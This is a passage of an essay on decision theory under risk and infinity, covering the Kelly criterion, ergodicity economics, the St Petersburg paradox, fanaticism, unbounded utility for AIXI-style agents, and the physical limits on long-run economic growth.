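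Betting more than the Kelly stake is harder to defend on their view, since it lowers growth and increases risk. They say that doubling the stake brings growth to about zero, and on the 60% coin growth turns negative once the stake passes about 39%. They therefore think nobody should bet more than the Kelly stake. But Tom's expected wealth is over 30 times Dick's, and an investor who cares enough about expected wealth can reasonably reply that they weren't trying to maximise growth.

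Ziemba also points to successful investors. He taught the Kelly approach to Jim Simons, whose Medallion fund makes thousands of trades lasting a few seconds each, close to the situation in Breiman's theorems. He argues that Warren Buffett and George Soros also bet like Kelly investors, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial. Even if he is right, these examples are weak support for the approach, because investors who bet as heavily and lost are much less famous.

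Harry Markowitz, quoted in Ziemba, said that the Kelly rule becomes optimal as the number of bets grows if utility depends on the growth rate achieved, but may never come close to the best strategy if utility depends on final wealth. This is correct, but few people have growth itself as their goal. Someone who cared only about long-run growth wouldn't mind losing 99% of their wealth once, just as the trillionfold advantage on path A counted for nothing.

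Cherubini (2025), in *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk*, finds that the Kelly stake is too large to maximise average growth unless log returns follow a normal distribution. In his model, market time runs at a random speed, and he averages wealth over the possible speeds before calculating growth. For a coin bet with his main example of a random clock, this gives the same formula as expected power utility with η = 1.5, which explains why he recommends a smaller stake. His result doesn't contradict Breiman's theorems, which concern the growth that a bettor almost surely experiences and don't require normal returns.

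### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists have been wrong to average wealth over possible outcomes instead of over time. A quantity is ergodic, in his sense, if its expected value equals its average over time. Wealth in repeated bets usually isn't ergodic. Peters and Alexander Adamou illustrate this in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* with a fair coin that raises wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, while median wealth is about 0.5% of it.

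Economists were already familiar with similar gambles. Fight Finance's *Coin flip games* gives one that Samuelson used in 1971, which turns each dollar into $2.70 or $0.30. The mean return is 50%, but a win and a loss together turn a dollar into 81 cents. A player doesn't have to refuse Peters's coin if smaller stakes are available. Someone who risks a quarter of their wealth each round can expect it to grow by about 0.6% a round in the long run.

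Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that expected values are meaningful only in special circumstances, and propose maximising time-average growth instead. When gains and losses multiply wealth, this leads to the same choices as maximising log utility. When they add or subtract fixed amounts, it leads to the same choices as maximising linear utility. On this view, Bernoulli's formula was right but his reason for it was wrong. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* reinterprets his logarithm as a growth rate and argues that a free choice of utility function can justify reckless behaviour.

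If this is right, people's attitudes to risk should change with the kind of gamble. Meder and colleagues tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. Participants chose between gambles that added or subtracted money in one condition and multiplied their money in the other. Their choices fitted roughly linear utility in the first condition and roughly logarithmic utility in the second, as Peters predicted.

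Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, criticise an early version of the experiment. Participants made 312 choices in each condition, but the experimenters carried out only ten, chosen at random, and paid only the final amount, so it is a mistake to treat each choice as if it were the only one. The effects of multiplication are also harder to work out, so participants may simply have been more cautious when they were less sure of the odds. The experiment therefore can't show that people were trying to maximise growth.

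They also deny that expected utility relies on ergodicity. It's a way to choose between probabilities of outcomes, even for a decision made only once, and nobody has to receive the average. To show that growth can be a bad guide, they compare two processes that each run for three rounds, starting with $10,000. In process A, wealth falls to a thousandth of its value every round. In process B, wealth rises tenfold with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise shrinks by a factor of 10^200,000. Process A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare loss is so extreme, but A is certain to leave less than a cent, while B almost always leaves $10 million.

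Peters could reply that three rounds isn't the long run. That seems fair, but then a person with a limited number of choices needs some other reason to maximise growth.

The economist Alexis Akira Toda is harsher. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda 2023) compares the two approaches for an investor who divides money between a risky fund and a safe one. If the risky fund returns μ on average with volatility σ and the safe one returns r, the growth rule puts a share (μ − r)/σ² into the risky fund. Maximising expected power utility gives (μ − r)/(ησ²), so the two agree only at η = 1. With an extra return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, an investor following the growth rule would borrow to put 125% of their wealth into the risky fund, while an expected-utility investor with η = 2 would put in 62.5%.

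Toda then asks what the growth rule recommends to someone who earns, consumes and saves over three periods of life, and finds no answer. This is a serious gap, because someone who only wanted wealth to grow would never consume any of it. His charge of pseudoscience is less convincing, since he accepts that the portfolio formula is testable, as is the prediction about changing risk attitudes.

On the other side, Peters and Adamou overstate their case in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* when they write that expected-utility maximisers are guaranteed to lose actual utility over time unless their utility function matches the growth rule. Harriet is a counterexample. Her utility isn't logarithmic, but her wealth almost surely grows without limit on the 60% coin.

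Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) compares policies that switch from a risky action to a safe one at different probabilities of the worst outcome. With Peters's payoffs, a policy based on expected value accepts the gamble until the chance of tails reaches 56%, while one based on growth stops at 44%. In very long runs, extreme gains become so rare that the average an agent observes comes close to typical growth. A trillion simulated runs of 100 all-in bets on the 60% coin would almost certainly give an average of zero instead of 83 million. But that zero is an error in estimating the mean, and an agent that knew the odds and wanted the highest expected wealth would still go all in.

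*Beyond expected value* (2025) proposes an objective that combines expected reward and time-average growth, using a weight λ between 0 and 1. The designer has to choose λ, which no theorem about the long run can determine. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* instead divides average log growth by its standard deviation. By this measure, one should not bet at all on the same 60% coin.

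### Which limit comes first

For any fixed number of bets, the all-in bettor has the highest expected wealth, and that expectation grows without limit as the number of bets rises. But if the betting never stops, the bettor's wealth almost surely falls to zero and stays there, so the expected value of their limiting wealth is zero. Anyone who says that a strategy is best "in the long run" therefore has to say whether they mean the limit of expected wealth or the expected value of limiting wealth.

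Robert Merton and Samuelson found a subtler mistake of this kind. As bets accumulate, the distribution of wealth approaches a log-normal shape, in which the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve. The mistake is to use that shape to calculate expected utility after many bets. The summary of their 1974 paper, *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, calls this "a fallacious manipulation of double limits". For the Kelly bettor on the 60% coin, the log-normal formula overstates mean wealth by 7% after 100 bets and by 90% after 1,000, and its answer is about 620 times too high after 10,000. The error grows because the mean depends on increasingly rare outcomes, while the approximation gets better only for typical ones.

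Unlike Eve with her apple, Victor can't save himself by committing to stop. Even if he plans only 100 bets, his first loss comes after two and a half bets on average. He faces near-certain ruin even though the horizon and prizes are finite and he follows his best plan perfectly. This happens because his utility is linear, so a large enough gain always outweighs the risk of losing everything.

Victor's choice would look more sensible if he could divide all his money between 1,000 independent coins in each round, because his wealth would then rise by close to 20% nearly every time. Peters and Adamou accept expected values in cases like this, where people can pool their results. Even without pooling, maximising everyone's total wealth favours the all-in strategy. Among 10^24 separate bettors, about 65 would be expected to survive 100 rounds, and they would own everything. Their total wealth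 would be about 1.6 million times that of 10^24 Kelly bettors. If utility is linear in wealth, a maximiser of total utility would also prefer the all-in strategy, and would want each of the 65 survivors to stake everything again.

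## What happens when the possible prizes have no upper limit?

Victor, who stakes everything on every toss of the 60% coin, can say what a hundred bets are worth to him. But if a gamble has no largest prize, it may be impossible to say what even one play is worth. The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble, which Bernoulli discussed in 1738. The player wins 2 if a fair coin first lands heads on toss 1, 4 if on toss 2, 8 if on toss 3, and so on.

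If the prizes are ducats, falling marginal utility makes the gamble's value finite. A player with log utility and no other money should value it at exactly 4 ducats. But if utility has no upper limit, someone can choose prizes whose utilities double with each toss, which makes the expected utility infinite. The prizes below are therefore in units of utility, or in dollars for people who value each dollar as much as the last.

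### A gamble without a fair price

Most plays end quickly. Half of all players win 2, and only one in 512 wins 1,024 or more. Now suppose the game stops after n tosses and pays nothing if heads hasn't come by then. The expected prize is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + … + (1/2^n × 2^n) = n.

The full gamble never gives a smaller prize than this shortened version and sometimes gives a larger one, so it must be worth more than n. This holds for every n, so the full gamble is worth more than any finite sum, although each of its prizes is finite.

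Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, ask what an imaginary bidder, Lin, should offer for a ticket to play. Any finite bid is too low. A bid worth more than any finite amount of money, such as a priceless artwork or true love, is too high, because keeping it is better than whatever the ticket turns out to pay. Every possible outcome is worth either less or more than the ticket, so the ticket has no fair price.

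We can't imagine an outcome worth exactly as much as a St Petersburg ticket. By contrast, a bet that pays a dollar if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar, and we can easily imagine a coin of that value, even though no mint makes one.

### Would an infinite number do?

Ord uses the hyperreal numbers to value the gamble anyway. He goes through the levels of utility in order and adds up what each contributes to the expected value. Levels 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute 1 each, and all other levels contribute nothing. The running total after level n is therefore log2 n, rounded down. With ω in place of n, the gamble is worth

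⌊log2 ω⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This number is infinite but far smaller than ω. Ord calls it a "lesser infinity", and shows that no gamble with finite prizes can be worth more than a lesser infinity. A one-in-a-trillion chance of one unit of utility a year for ever, which has a total of ω, therefore beats the St Petersburg gamble.

Ord admits that the answer depends on the order of addition. If we add up the contributions toss by toss, we get 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is ω. This order has the advantage that doubling every prize exactly doubles the gamble's value. Under Ord's order, doubling the prizes gives 2⌊log2 ω⌋ − 2, because one fewer prize fits below any given level. But adding toss by toss makes the value depend on how the organiser runs the game. If the organiser reveals the tosses two at a time, each step adds 2 and the total becomes 2ω, even though the prizes and their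 chances are the same. That seems worse than failing to double exactly, so Ord probably picked the better order.

Neither order avoids Russell and Isaacs's argument. A stream that yields one unit of utility in years 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing in other years, also has the hyperreal sum ⌊log2 ω⌋, so on Ord's theory it is worth exactly as much as the gamble. Yet someone who owns the stream will get more than the gamble yields, however the coin lands. Russell and Isaacs point out that the same problem arises with any other kind of number, because a sure outcome of that value would be either better than every prize or no better than some finite one. Ord describes his project as complementary to theirs. Hyperreal values may still help to compare gambles of this kind with each other, but they can't be amounts that Lin should give up for the gamble.

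### Fifty dollars for nothing

Lin gets her St Petersburg ticket cheaply. She then sees an advert from someone offering $100 plus a St Petersburg ticket for a different coin in exchange for a ticket like hers. The ride there and back costs $50. The two tickets are equally good, so the swap would leave her $50 ahead, and she goes. On the porch she checks her phone and learns that the other coin first landed heads on its fourth toss, which makes the other ticket worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more than any finite sum, including the $116 she would get from the swap. She goes home without knocking and has lost the $50 she spent on the ride.

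She would have gone home after any other result too, because every result is finite. Ord's numbers don't help her either, since $116 is less than ⌊log2 ω⌋.

Foresight would stop Lin from making this trip, but she would still lose money in a similar case. Suppose the other ticket's owner will come to her house unless she pays $50. The visitor will first tell Lin what her ticket is worth, then offer to swap tickets if she adds $100. Lin knows that whatever her ticket is worth, she will be disappointed and accept the swap. She would rather lose $50 now than $100 later, so she pays the visitor to stay away. She would have lost nothing by letting the visitor in and refusing the swap.

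Russell and Isaacs trace both losses to Lin's violation of what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into a list, possibly endless, of separate cases, each with some chance of being true. If option B is at least as good as option A in every case, then B is at least as good overall. If B is also better in some case, B is better overall.

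If we divide the possibilities by how Lin's coin lands, her ticket is worth something finite in every case, so the other ticket is better. If we divide them by how the other coin lands, her ticket is better in every case. The principle would then imply that each ticket is better than the other.

The statistician Leonard Savage made the version with a finite list a foundation of expected utility theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for Savage's principle apply just as well to endless lists. People who violate either version can end up with a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another they could have followed. They can also end up paying to avoid information or rejecting good advice. For example, a friend who shared Lin's values and had seen the second ticket's result would tell her to keep her own ticket, whatever that result was. Before the trip, Lin would rather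 commit to the swap than follow that advice.

The principle doesn't rule out infinite value. Russell and Isaacs imagine Maggie, who thinks a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She always picks the option with the higher chance of the aquarium, and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. Her preferences are consistent with the principle because nothing is better than the aquarium. Lin's problem comes from an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last.

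### Bets that are all good and lose together

Vann McGee's series of bets leads to a certain loss, although no gamble in it has infinite value. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, the bettor can accept or refuse each bet in the following endless series.

| Bet | First tails on toss 1 (chance 1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) | Expected gain |
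|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1.50 |
| 2 | −$4 | +$9 | 0 | 0 | $0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −$10 | +$21 | 0 | $0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −$22 | +$45 | $0.0625 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$46 | $0.03125 |
| All bets | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | |

Bet 5 also wins $93 if the first tails comes on toss 5. Every bet is favourable, and the expected gains add up to $2. But wherever the first tails comes, the bettor wins one bet, loses a dollar more on the next, and ends up $1 down. (Bet 1 also loses $1 if tails never comes, which has a probability of zero.)

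We can see what happens to the $2 if we look at stopping early. Someone who takes only the first ten bets has a 511 in 512 chance of losing $1 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069, for an average gain of just under $2. Each further bet makes the big win larger and less likely. Someone who takes all the bets has no chance of a big win and loses $1.

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that this shows the bettor is irrational. If the bettor has to choose all at once, the case is like Eve's apple, where no set is best and no one is obliged to take everything. Some sets don't even have an expected value. If the bettor takes only the odd-numbered bets, the terms in the sum are 1.5, −2.5, 2.6, −2.9, 2.9 and so on, so the running total never settles on one value.

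They also doubt that unbounded utility is to blame. Each losing bet can be divided among many people so that nobody risks more than $1 and everyone stands to win more than $2. Each person then has a good bet, even if their utility is bounded, yet the group as a whole is certain to lose money. An endless line of friends can get a similar result without gambling. If friend 1 gives $1 to friend 0, friend 2 gives $2 to friend 1, and so on, everyone ends up a dollar richer.

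A sure loss can also come from just two trades. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a pair of lottery tickets, A and B, each with infinite expected value. Whatever A is worth, B is worth more on average. If A is worth $4, for example, B has a 3/7 chance of being worth $8 and a 4/7 chance of being worth $2, for an average of $4.57. The same holds with A and B reversed. An owner of A who reasons case by case will pay a cent to swap it for B, then another cent to swap back.

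Russell and Isaacs accept the defence of McGee's bettor but deny that it covers cases like Lin's. When every available set of bets is worse than some other, nobody can be blamed for choosing one that could be better. But Lin had only a few options, and staying at home was a perfectly good one. Arntzenius and colleagues could instead use their other defence of Eve, that she can't bind herself. Russell and Isaacs observe that this defence has nothing to do with infinity and would equally excuse someone who violates Savage's finite principle. I think they are right. Anyone who excuses Lin has to explain why the same excuse doesn't undermine expected utility theory in ordinary cases.

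Still, Russell and Isaacs aren't sure that her preferences are irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. That preference seems sane. But unless he values some finite lifespan infinitely more than a dollar, his preferences also allow a St Petersburg gamble.

### No consistent ranking of all gambles

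The AI researcher Paul Christiano has reduced the conflict to a few axioms that don't mention expected utility, or even require a utility function. His simplest result concerns any preferences between gambles with three properties:

- Antisymmetry: no two gambles are each better than the other.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that a half chance of the next prize, and otherwise nothing, is always better than the present prize for certain.
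- Dominance: if a gamble leads to further gambles, improving every one of them improves the whole.

No preferences have all three, as the following gamble shows. Its prizes are worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Suppose each prize is replaced with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Each replacement is an improvement, since, for example, a half chance of 3 is better than 1 for certain. By dominance, the new gamble is therefore better than the original. But the new gamble has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of giving 1, a 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 chance of giving 3, and so on, and gives nothing the other half of the time. These are the same chances and prizes as in the original, so the gamble would have to be better than itself, which is impossible.

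Some people would give up dominance and treat all gambles of infinite value as equally good or as incomparable. This is harder if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose the prizes are 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. If we group them in pairs, starting with 1 and −3, then 9 and −27, every pair is worse than nothing. If we instead leave the 1 on its own and pair −3 with 9, then −27 with 81, every part is better than nothing.

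This contradiction needs only a weak form of dominance. If every gamble in a mixture is better than some fixed outcome, the mixture must be better than that outcome, and if every gamble is worse, the mixture must be worse. In a later version, Christiano weakens this condition so that the mixture only has to be at least as good, but assumes that preferences are transitive.

The main objection is that these results cover every gamble anyone could write down, and an agent doesn't need preferences about all of them. Expected utility works if each gamble has only finitely many possible prizes, even if there is no limit to how large the prizes can be across all gambles. It can also work for a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes, if their probabilities shrink fast enough. For example, a gamble that pays 2^n with probability 1/4^n for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, and otherwise nothing, has an expected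 value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1. In 1975, Peter Fishburn gave axioms for expected utility that allow unbounded utility but restrict the gambles to those with finite expected utility.

Christiano replies that safe gambles stop being safe when people look further ahead. Suppose a child may one day face any of infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many possible outcomes. The child's parents then face infinitely many possible outcomes when they decide how to bring the child up. Someone might also offer the parents a real St Petersburg gamble. If they give this any positive probability and would accept the gamble, their present choice already has infinite expected value.

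The objection is logically correct, because unbounded preferences can be consistent if the gambles they cover are restricted. But people's beliefs determine which gambles they face, and they can't adjust their beliefs just to keep the sums finite.

### Beliefs that make every sum diverge

Forming beliefs with a universal prior always breaks the restriction. Such a prior gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express, usually more to those with shorter programs. Theoretical models of AI, of which Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best known, use these priors because these priors assume very little about the world.

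De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that enters a number into an unknown environment and gets back a number on which its utility depends. The agent has seen finitely many results and gives some probability to every computable rule that fits them. De Blanc proves that if the utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every input the agent hasn't tried is undefined.

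The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce extremely large numbers. If all programs are listed in order, B(x) is the largest number that any of the first x programs returns for the chosen input. No computer can calculate B, and any function that a computer can calculate is smaller than B at infinitely many values of x. The probabilities in a universal prior may shrink quickly, but de Blanc assumes that they stay above some positive function that a computer can calculate. So for infinitely many hypotheses, the size of the utility is greater than 1 divided by the probability. Each of these hypotheses adds or subtracts at least 1, so the sum can't converge.

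Choosing a utility function that grows slowly, such as log c or log log c, doesn't help, because some other short program returns a number large enough to make up for it. More evidence doesn't help either, because for any finite set of observations there is a rule that fits them all and gives an enormous prize next time.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result from single inputs to whole policies, for an agent whose utility depends on what it perceives. He considers several ways to avoid it. The agent could rule out some computable environments in advance, care about something other than its perceptions, or have a utility function that nobody can compute. For example, if utility is the length of the shortest program that would produce the agent's perceptions, it is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected value. An uncomputable goal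 seems odd, though, for an agent that has to act on it. De Blanc thinks bounded utility may be the simplest choice.

### The argument for fanaticism

Even a gamble with finitely many prizes can cause trouble. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, then 1,000 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than 1 in 10^21, and the owner dies that night.

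The story is an argument for fanaticism, which Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines as follows. For any finite value v, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite value V such that V with that probability is better than v for certain. The argument has three steps:

1. Whatever payoff someone might get, and however likely it is, a large enough payoff makes up for losing a thousandth of that probability.
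2. If one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
3. Enough cuts of a thousandth bring any probability as close to zero as we like. About 13,800 of them bring certainty down to one in a million.

The argument doesn't assume that anyone should maximise expected value. Beckstead and Thomas turn it into a trilemma, in which every theory of risky choice must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, one should take the long shot, much as a fanatic would. Under a timid theory, one should sometimes refuse a slightly riskier option however much better the payoff becomes. Under a non-transitive theory, one should accept every swap but not the whole series, so step 2 is false.

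Suppose that n extra years of life are worth n/(n + 1), which never reaches 1. The ticket holder should then accept the devil's first three swaps and refuse the fourth, because the first three raise expected utility to 0.9960 and the fourth would lower it to 0.9959. Expected value theory is timid if value has an upper limit and reckless otherwise.

Step 1 is stronger than it seems. A commenter in the forum discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* points out that it always allows the chance of success to be cut by the same proportion. A weaker principle would require only that for any gamble there is a better one with some lower chance of success. Bounded utility satisfies this, but the cuts get smaller and smaller. In the example, someone who starts with a guaranteed year of life, worth 1/2, will never exchange it for a gamble that succeeds with probability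 1/2 or less. I am confident only of the weaker principle, since I have no clear view about whether 10^40,001 years at slightly worse odds beats 10^40,000.

In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10^100, and Wilkinson admits that this goes against his own intuition.

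He doesn't trust that intuition, though, because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to both sides, because people who can't tell those probabilities apart are also poor judges of the devil's later offers.

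According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, another problem with rejecting fanaticism is that decisions with high stakes and low probabilities will not match decisions about smaller stakes. With the utility function above, a 60% chance of 10 years is better than one year for certain, but a 60% chance of 10,000 years is worse than 1,000 years for certain. For years of life, this mismatch may simply reflect diminishing marginal utility. It is stranger if the payoffs are lives saved and each life matters as much as the last.

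Recklessness has its own problem, because it leads back to the St Petersburg paradox. Beckstead and Thomas start with any payoff and choose a second so large that a half chance of it is better than the first for certain. They choose a third so large that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, a fourth so large that an eighth chance of it is better than the third for certain, and so on. A reckless theory guarantees that such payoffs exist. They then combine all these chances into a single gamble. The gamble is at least as good as any one of its parts, so it is better than every prize it can pay. A reckless theory is therefore incompatible with at least one of two principles. The first is that a gamble that never turns out worse than another is at least as good as it. The second is that an option better than every possible result of a gamble is better than the gamble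 itself. Beckstead and Thomas find both principles compelling, and their construction does not use expected utility.

### Ancient Egypt and the empty chance

Derek Parfit argued that what happened in ancient Egypt shouldn't matter to whether people have children today. In his most distinctive defence of fanaticism, Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects it must let such events, which nobody can affect, influence which gambles are best.

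Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case. Suppose a distant galaxy has probability p of containing n good lives, which we can't influence. One option would create n lives here with a tiny probability q, in circumstances where the distant lives don't exist. The other would create N lives here with probability p, in the circumstances where they do. Let N be a trillion times n and p a trillion times q. The second option offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, so it seems obviously better.

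When all the lives are counted together, the first option raises the probability of n lives slightly, from p to p + q. The second leaves the probability at p and raises the number of lives to n + N. Under a timid theory, some increases in size don't outweigh slightly better odds, so in some case like this the second option isn't better. The existence of people in another galaxy, whom nobody here can help or harm, would then have reversed the obvious verdict.

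Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell attacked this kind of argument by showing that its principles also fail. Russell proved that if we accept two other ideas, we can't always ignore what we can't affect. The first is that gains far away can make up for losses nearby. The second, stochastic dominance, is that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some.

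Goodsell's 2021 theorem concerns gambles over who will exist. A St Petersburg example shows the conflict. Suppose there are groups of possible people, with 2 in group 1, 4 in group 2, 8 in group 3 and so on, and everyone who comes to exist will have an equally good life. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, plan A creates group n, while plan B creates all the groups before group n.

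| First heads | Chance | People under plan A | People under plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 2 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 6 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 14 |

Each possible person has the same chance of existing under both plans. For example, someone in group 3 exists under plan A if the first heads comes on toss 3, and under plan B if it comes later. Each of these has a probability of 1/8. So neither plan gives anybody better prospects than the other. But plan A always creates two more people than plan B. If more good lives are better, and it doesn't matter who has them, then plan A is better overall even though it gives no one better prospects.

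A maximiser of total welfare would probably choose plan A and accept this. That is awkward for anyone who thinks welfare matters because of the people who have it. The expected number of people is infinite under both plans, so we can't use standard expected values to explain the choice either.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson answers Russell and Goodsell by defending the premises of the Egyptology argument, which he still finds compelling. One natural defence is to keep the premises only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. The case for fanaticism would survive, because the devil's swaps and the donor's choice, with a finite number of future lives, involve only two outcomes each.

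According to a comment on the forum post *Why I'm a fanatic*, nearly all the reasons for accepting the finite principles also support the infinite ones, which imply something like bounded utility. A fanatic who makes an exception for infinite gambles therefore has to explain why those reasons stop applying there. Beckstead and Thomas make this harder by constructing such a gamble from the fanatic's own finite preferences.

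## Does a finite universe remove the problem?

Paths A and B grew for ever, and the St Petersburg gamble had no largest prize. An obvious objection is that nothing real is like this. Matter and energy are limited, nothing travels faster than light, and humanity will probably end one day. If every total that people can reach is finite, perhaps nobody needs to worry about the infinite ones.

### How long can growth last?

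In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that an economy growing by 2% a year would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes an earlier version of this argument by the economist Robin Hanson, in which output that keeps doubling every 15 years grows by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years. Reaching other galaxies wouldn't help, because ours holds most of the mass within a million light years.

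The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2009), objected that economics is about value, not matter. He asked why a shortage of atoms should stop everyone from having all they want if people enjoy virtual worlds as much as real ones. He is right that value needn't be proportional to matter, but it can still have a limit. A computer with N bits of memory has only 2^N possible states, so there is a highest value that any of them can have. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put the practical storage limit for a supercluster of galaxies at about 10^69 bits. If the value of a moment depends only on the state of such a machine, it has a maximum, though nobody knows how high, even for an objective with no upper limit.

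Settling space doesn't keep growth exponential either. A civilisation that expands at a constant speed fills a sphere, so its resources grow with the cube of time. Their growth rate is 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.03% after ten thousand years. Ord adds that if each new place offers a stock to use up once, instead of a steady flow, the resources available each year grow only with the square of time. In both cases the growth rate approaches zero.

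Even this growth has to stop, because space is expanding. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already so far away that light leaving here today will never reach them. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that settlers travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach 36 times as much matter as settlers travelling at 50%. The extra speed would greatly raise the level that growth reaches without permanently raising the growth rate.

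### What faster growth gains under a ceiling

Suppose consumption can never exceed 10^70 times A's starting level. A, which starts at 1 and grows at 2%, reaches this ceiling after 8,059 years. B, which starts at 0.5 and grows at 2.1%, reaches it after 7,708 years. B therefore gets 351 more years at the ceiling, but accumulates less utility than A on the way there. Once both have reached the ceiling, B's lead stops growing. That final lead equals the utility of 348 years at the ceiling if utility equals consumption, or 159 years with log utility.

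A lower ceiling can reverse the result. If people can become at most 1,000 times richer, A reaches the ceiling after 345 years and B after 362. B is behind A every year until then and level with it afterwards, so B has the lower total whatever the shape of the utility function. B overtakes A only if the ceiling is above the level where their paths cross, about a million times A's starting level.

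### When the end date moves

Arriving early is also less valuable if the end comes early too. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) distinguishes endings with a fixed date, such as the death of the sun or an asteroid impact, from those that depend on how far civilisation has progressed, such as a war with ever deadlier weapons or the exhaustion of resources.

If the end date is fixed, reaching every stage d years early replaces d years at the present level with d years at the final level. If the end also comes d years earlier, people lose d years at the present level and gain none at the final level. The essay compares this to skipping a good early track on an album and hearing nothing extra at the end. The loss doesn't show up in models with an endless future, because a later year can always replace a lost one. The essay likens this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays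 early investors with later investors' money.

Ord draws humanity's future as a curve of value per year, so the area under the curve is the total value. Besides advancements and speed-ups, he describes gains, which add a fixed amount to every year's value, and enhancements, which raise every year's value by the same percentage. In the table, value per year is 1 now (p), reaches 100 at the end (f) and averages 80 (a), and the future lasts T years.

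| Change | Effect on the total | If T is a million years | If T is a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of 1 year, fixed end | f − p | 99 | 99 |
| Advancement of 1 year, end moves | −p | −1 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1%, fixed end | (f − a) × (1 − 1/1.01) × T | 198,000 | 198 million |
| Speed-up of 1%, end moves | −a × (1 − 1/1.01) × T | −792,000 | −792 million |
| Gain of 0.01 a year | 0.01 × T | 10,000 | 10 million |
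| Enhancement of 1% | 0.01 × a × T | 800,000 | 800 million |

An advancement is worth no more in a longer future unless the final level is higher, while the value of each of the other changes grows in proportion to the future's length, T. Raising humanity's chance of surviving the present dangers from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected total by 81/80, so it is worth as much as an enhancement of 1.25%.

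Gains and enhancements are harder to achieve than the table suggests because, like speed-ups, they have to be changes that nobody else would have made later. Saving a species from extinction could count as a gain. Improving people's values would count as an enhancement if those values were about to become permanent. Ord thinks preventing extinction meets this condition most easily, because nobody can undo an extinction later.

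An advancement can still be good when the end moves. If progress skips a dangerous year, for example, people may avoid that year's risk of disaster.

### The cost of a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has 10^13 stars, that each could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second. That is enough for 10^38 minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay loses about 10^29 potential lives. With only biological humans, ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

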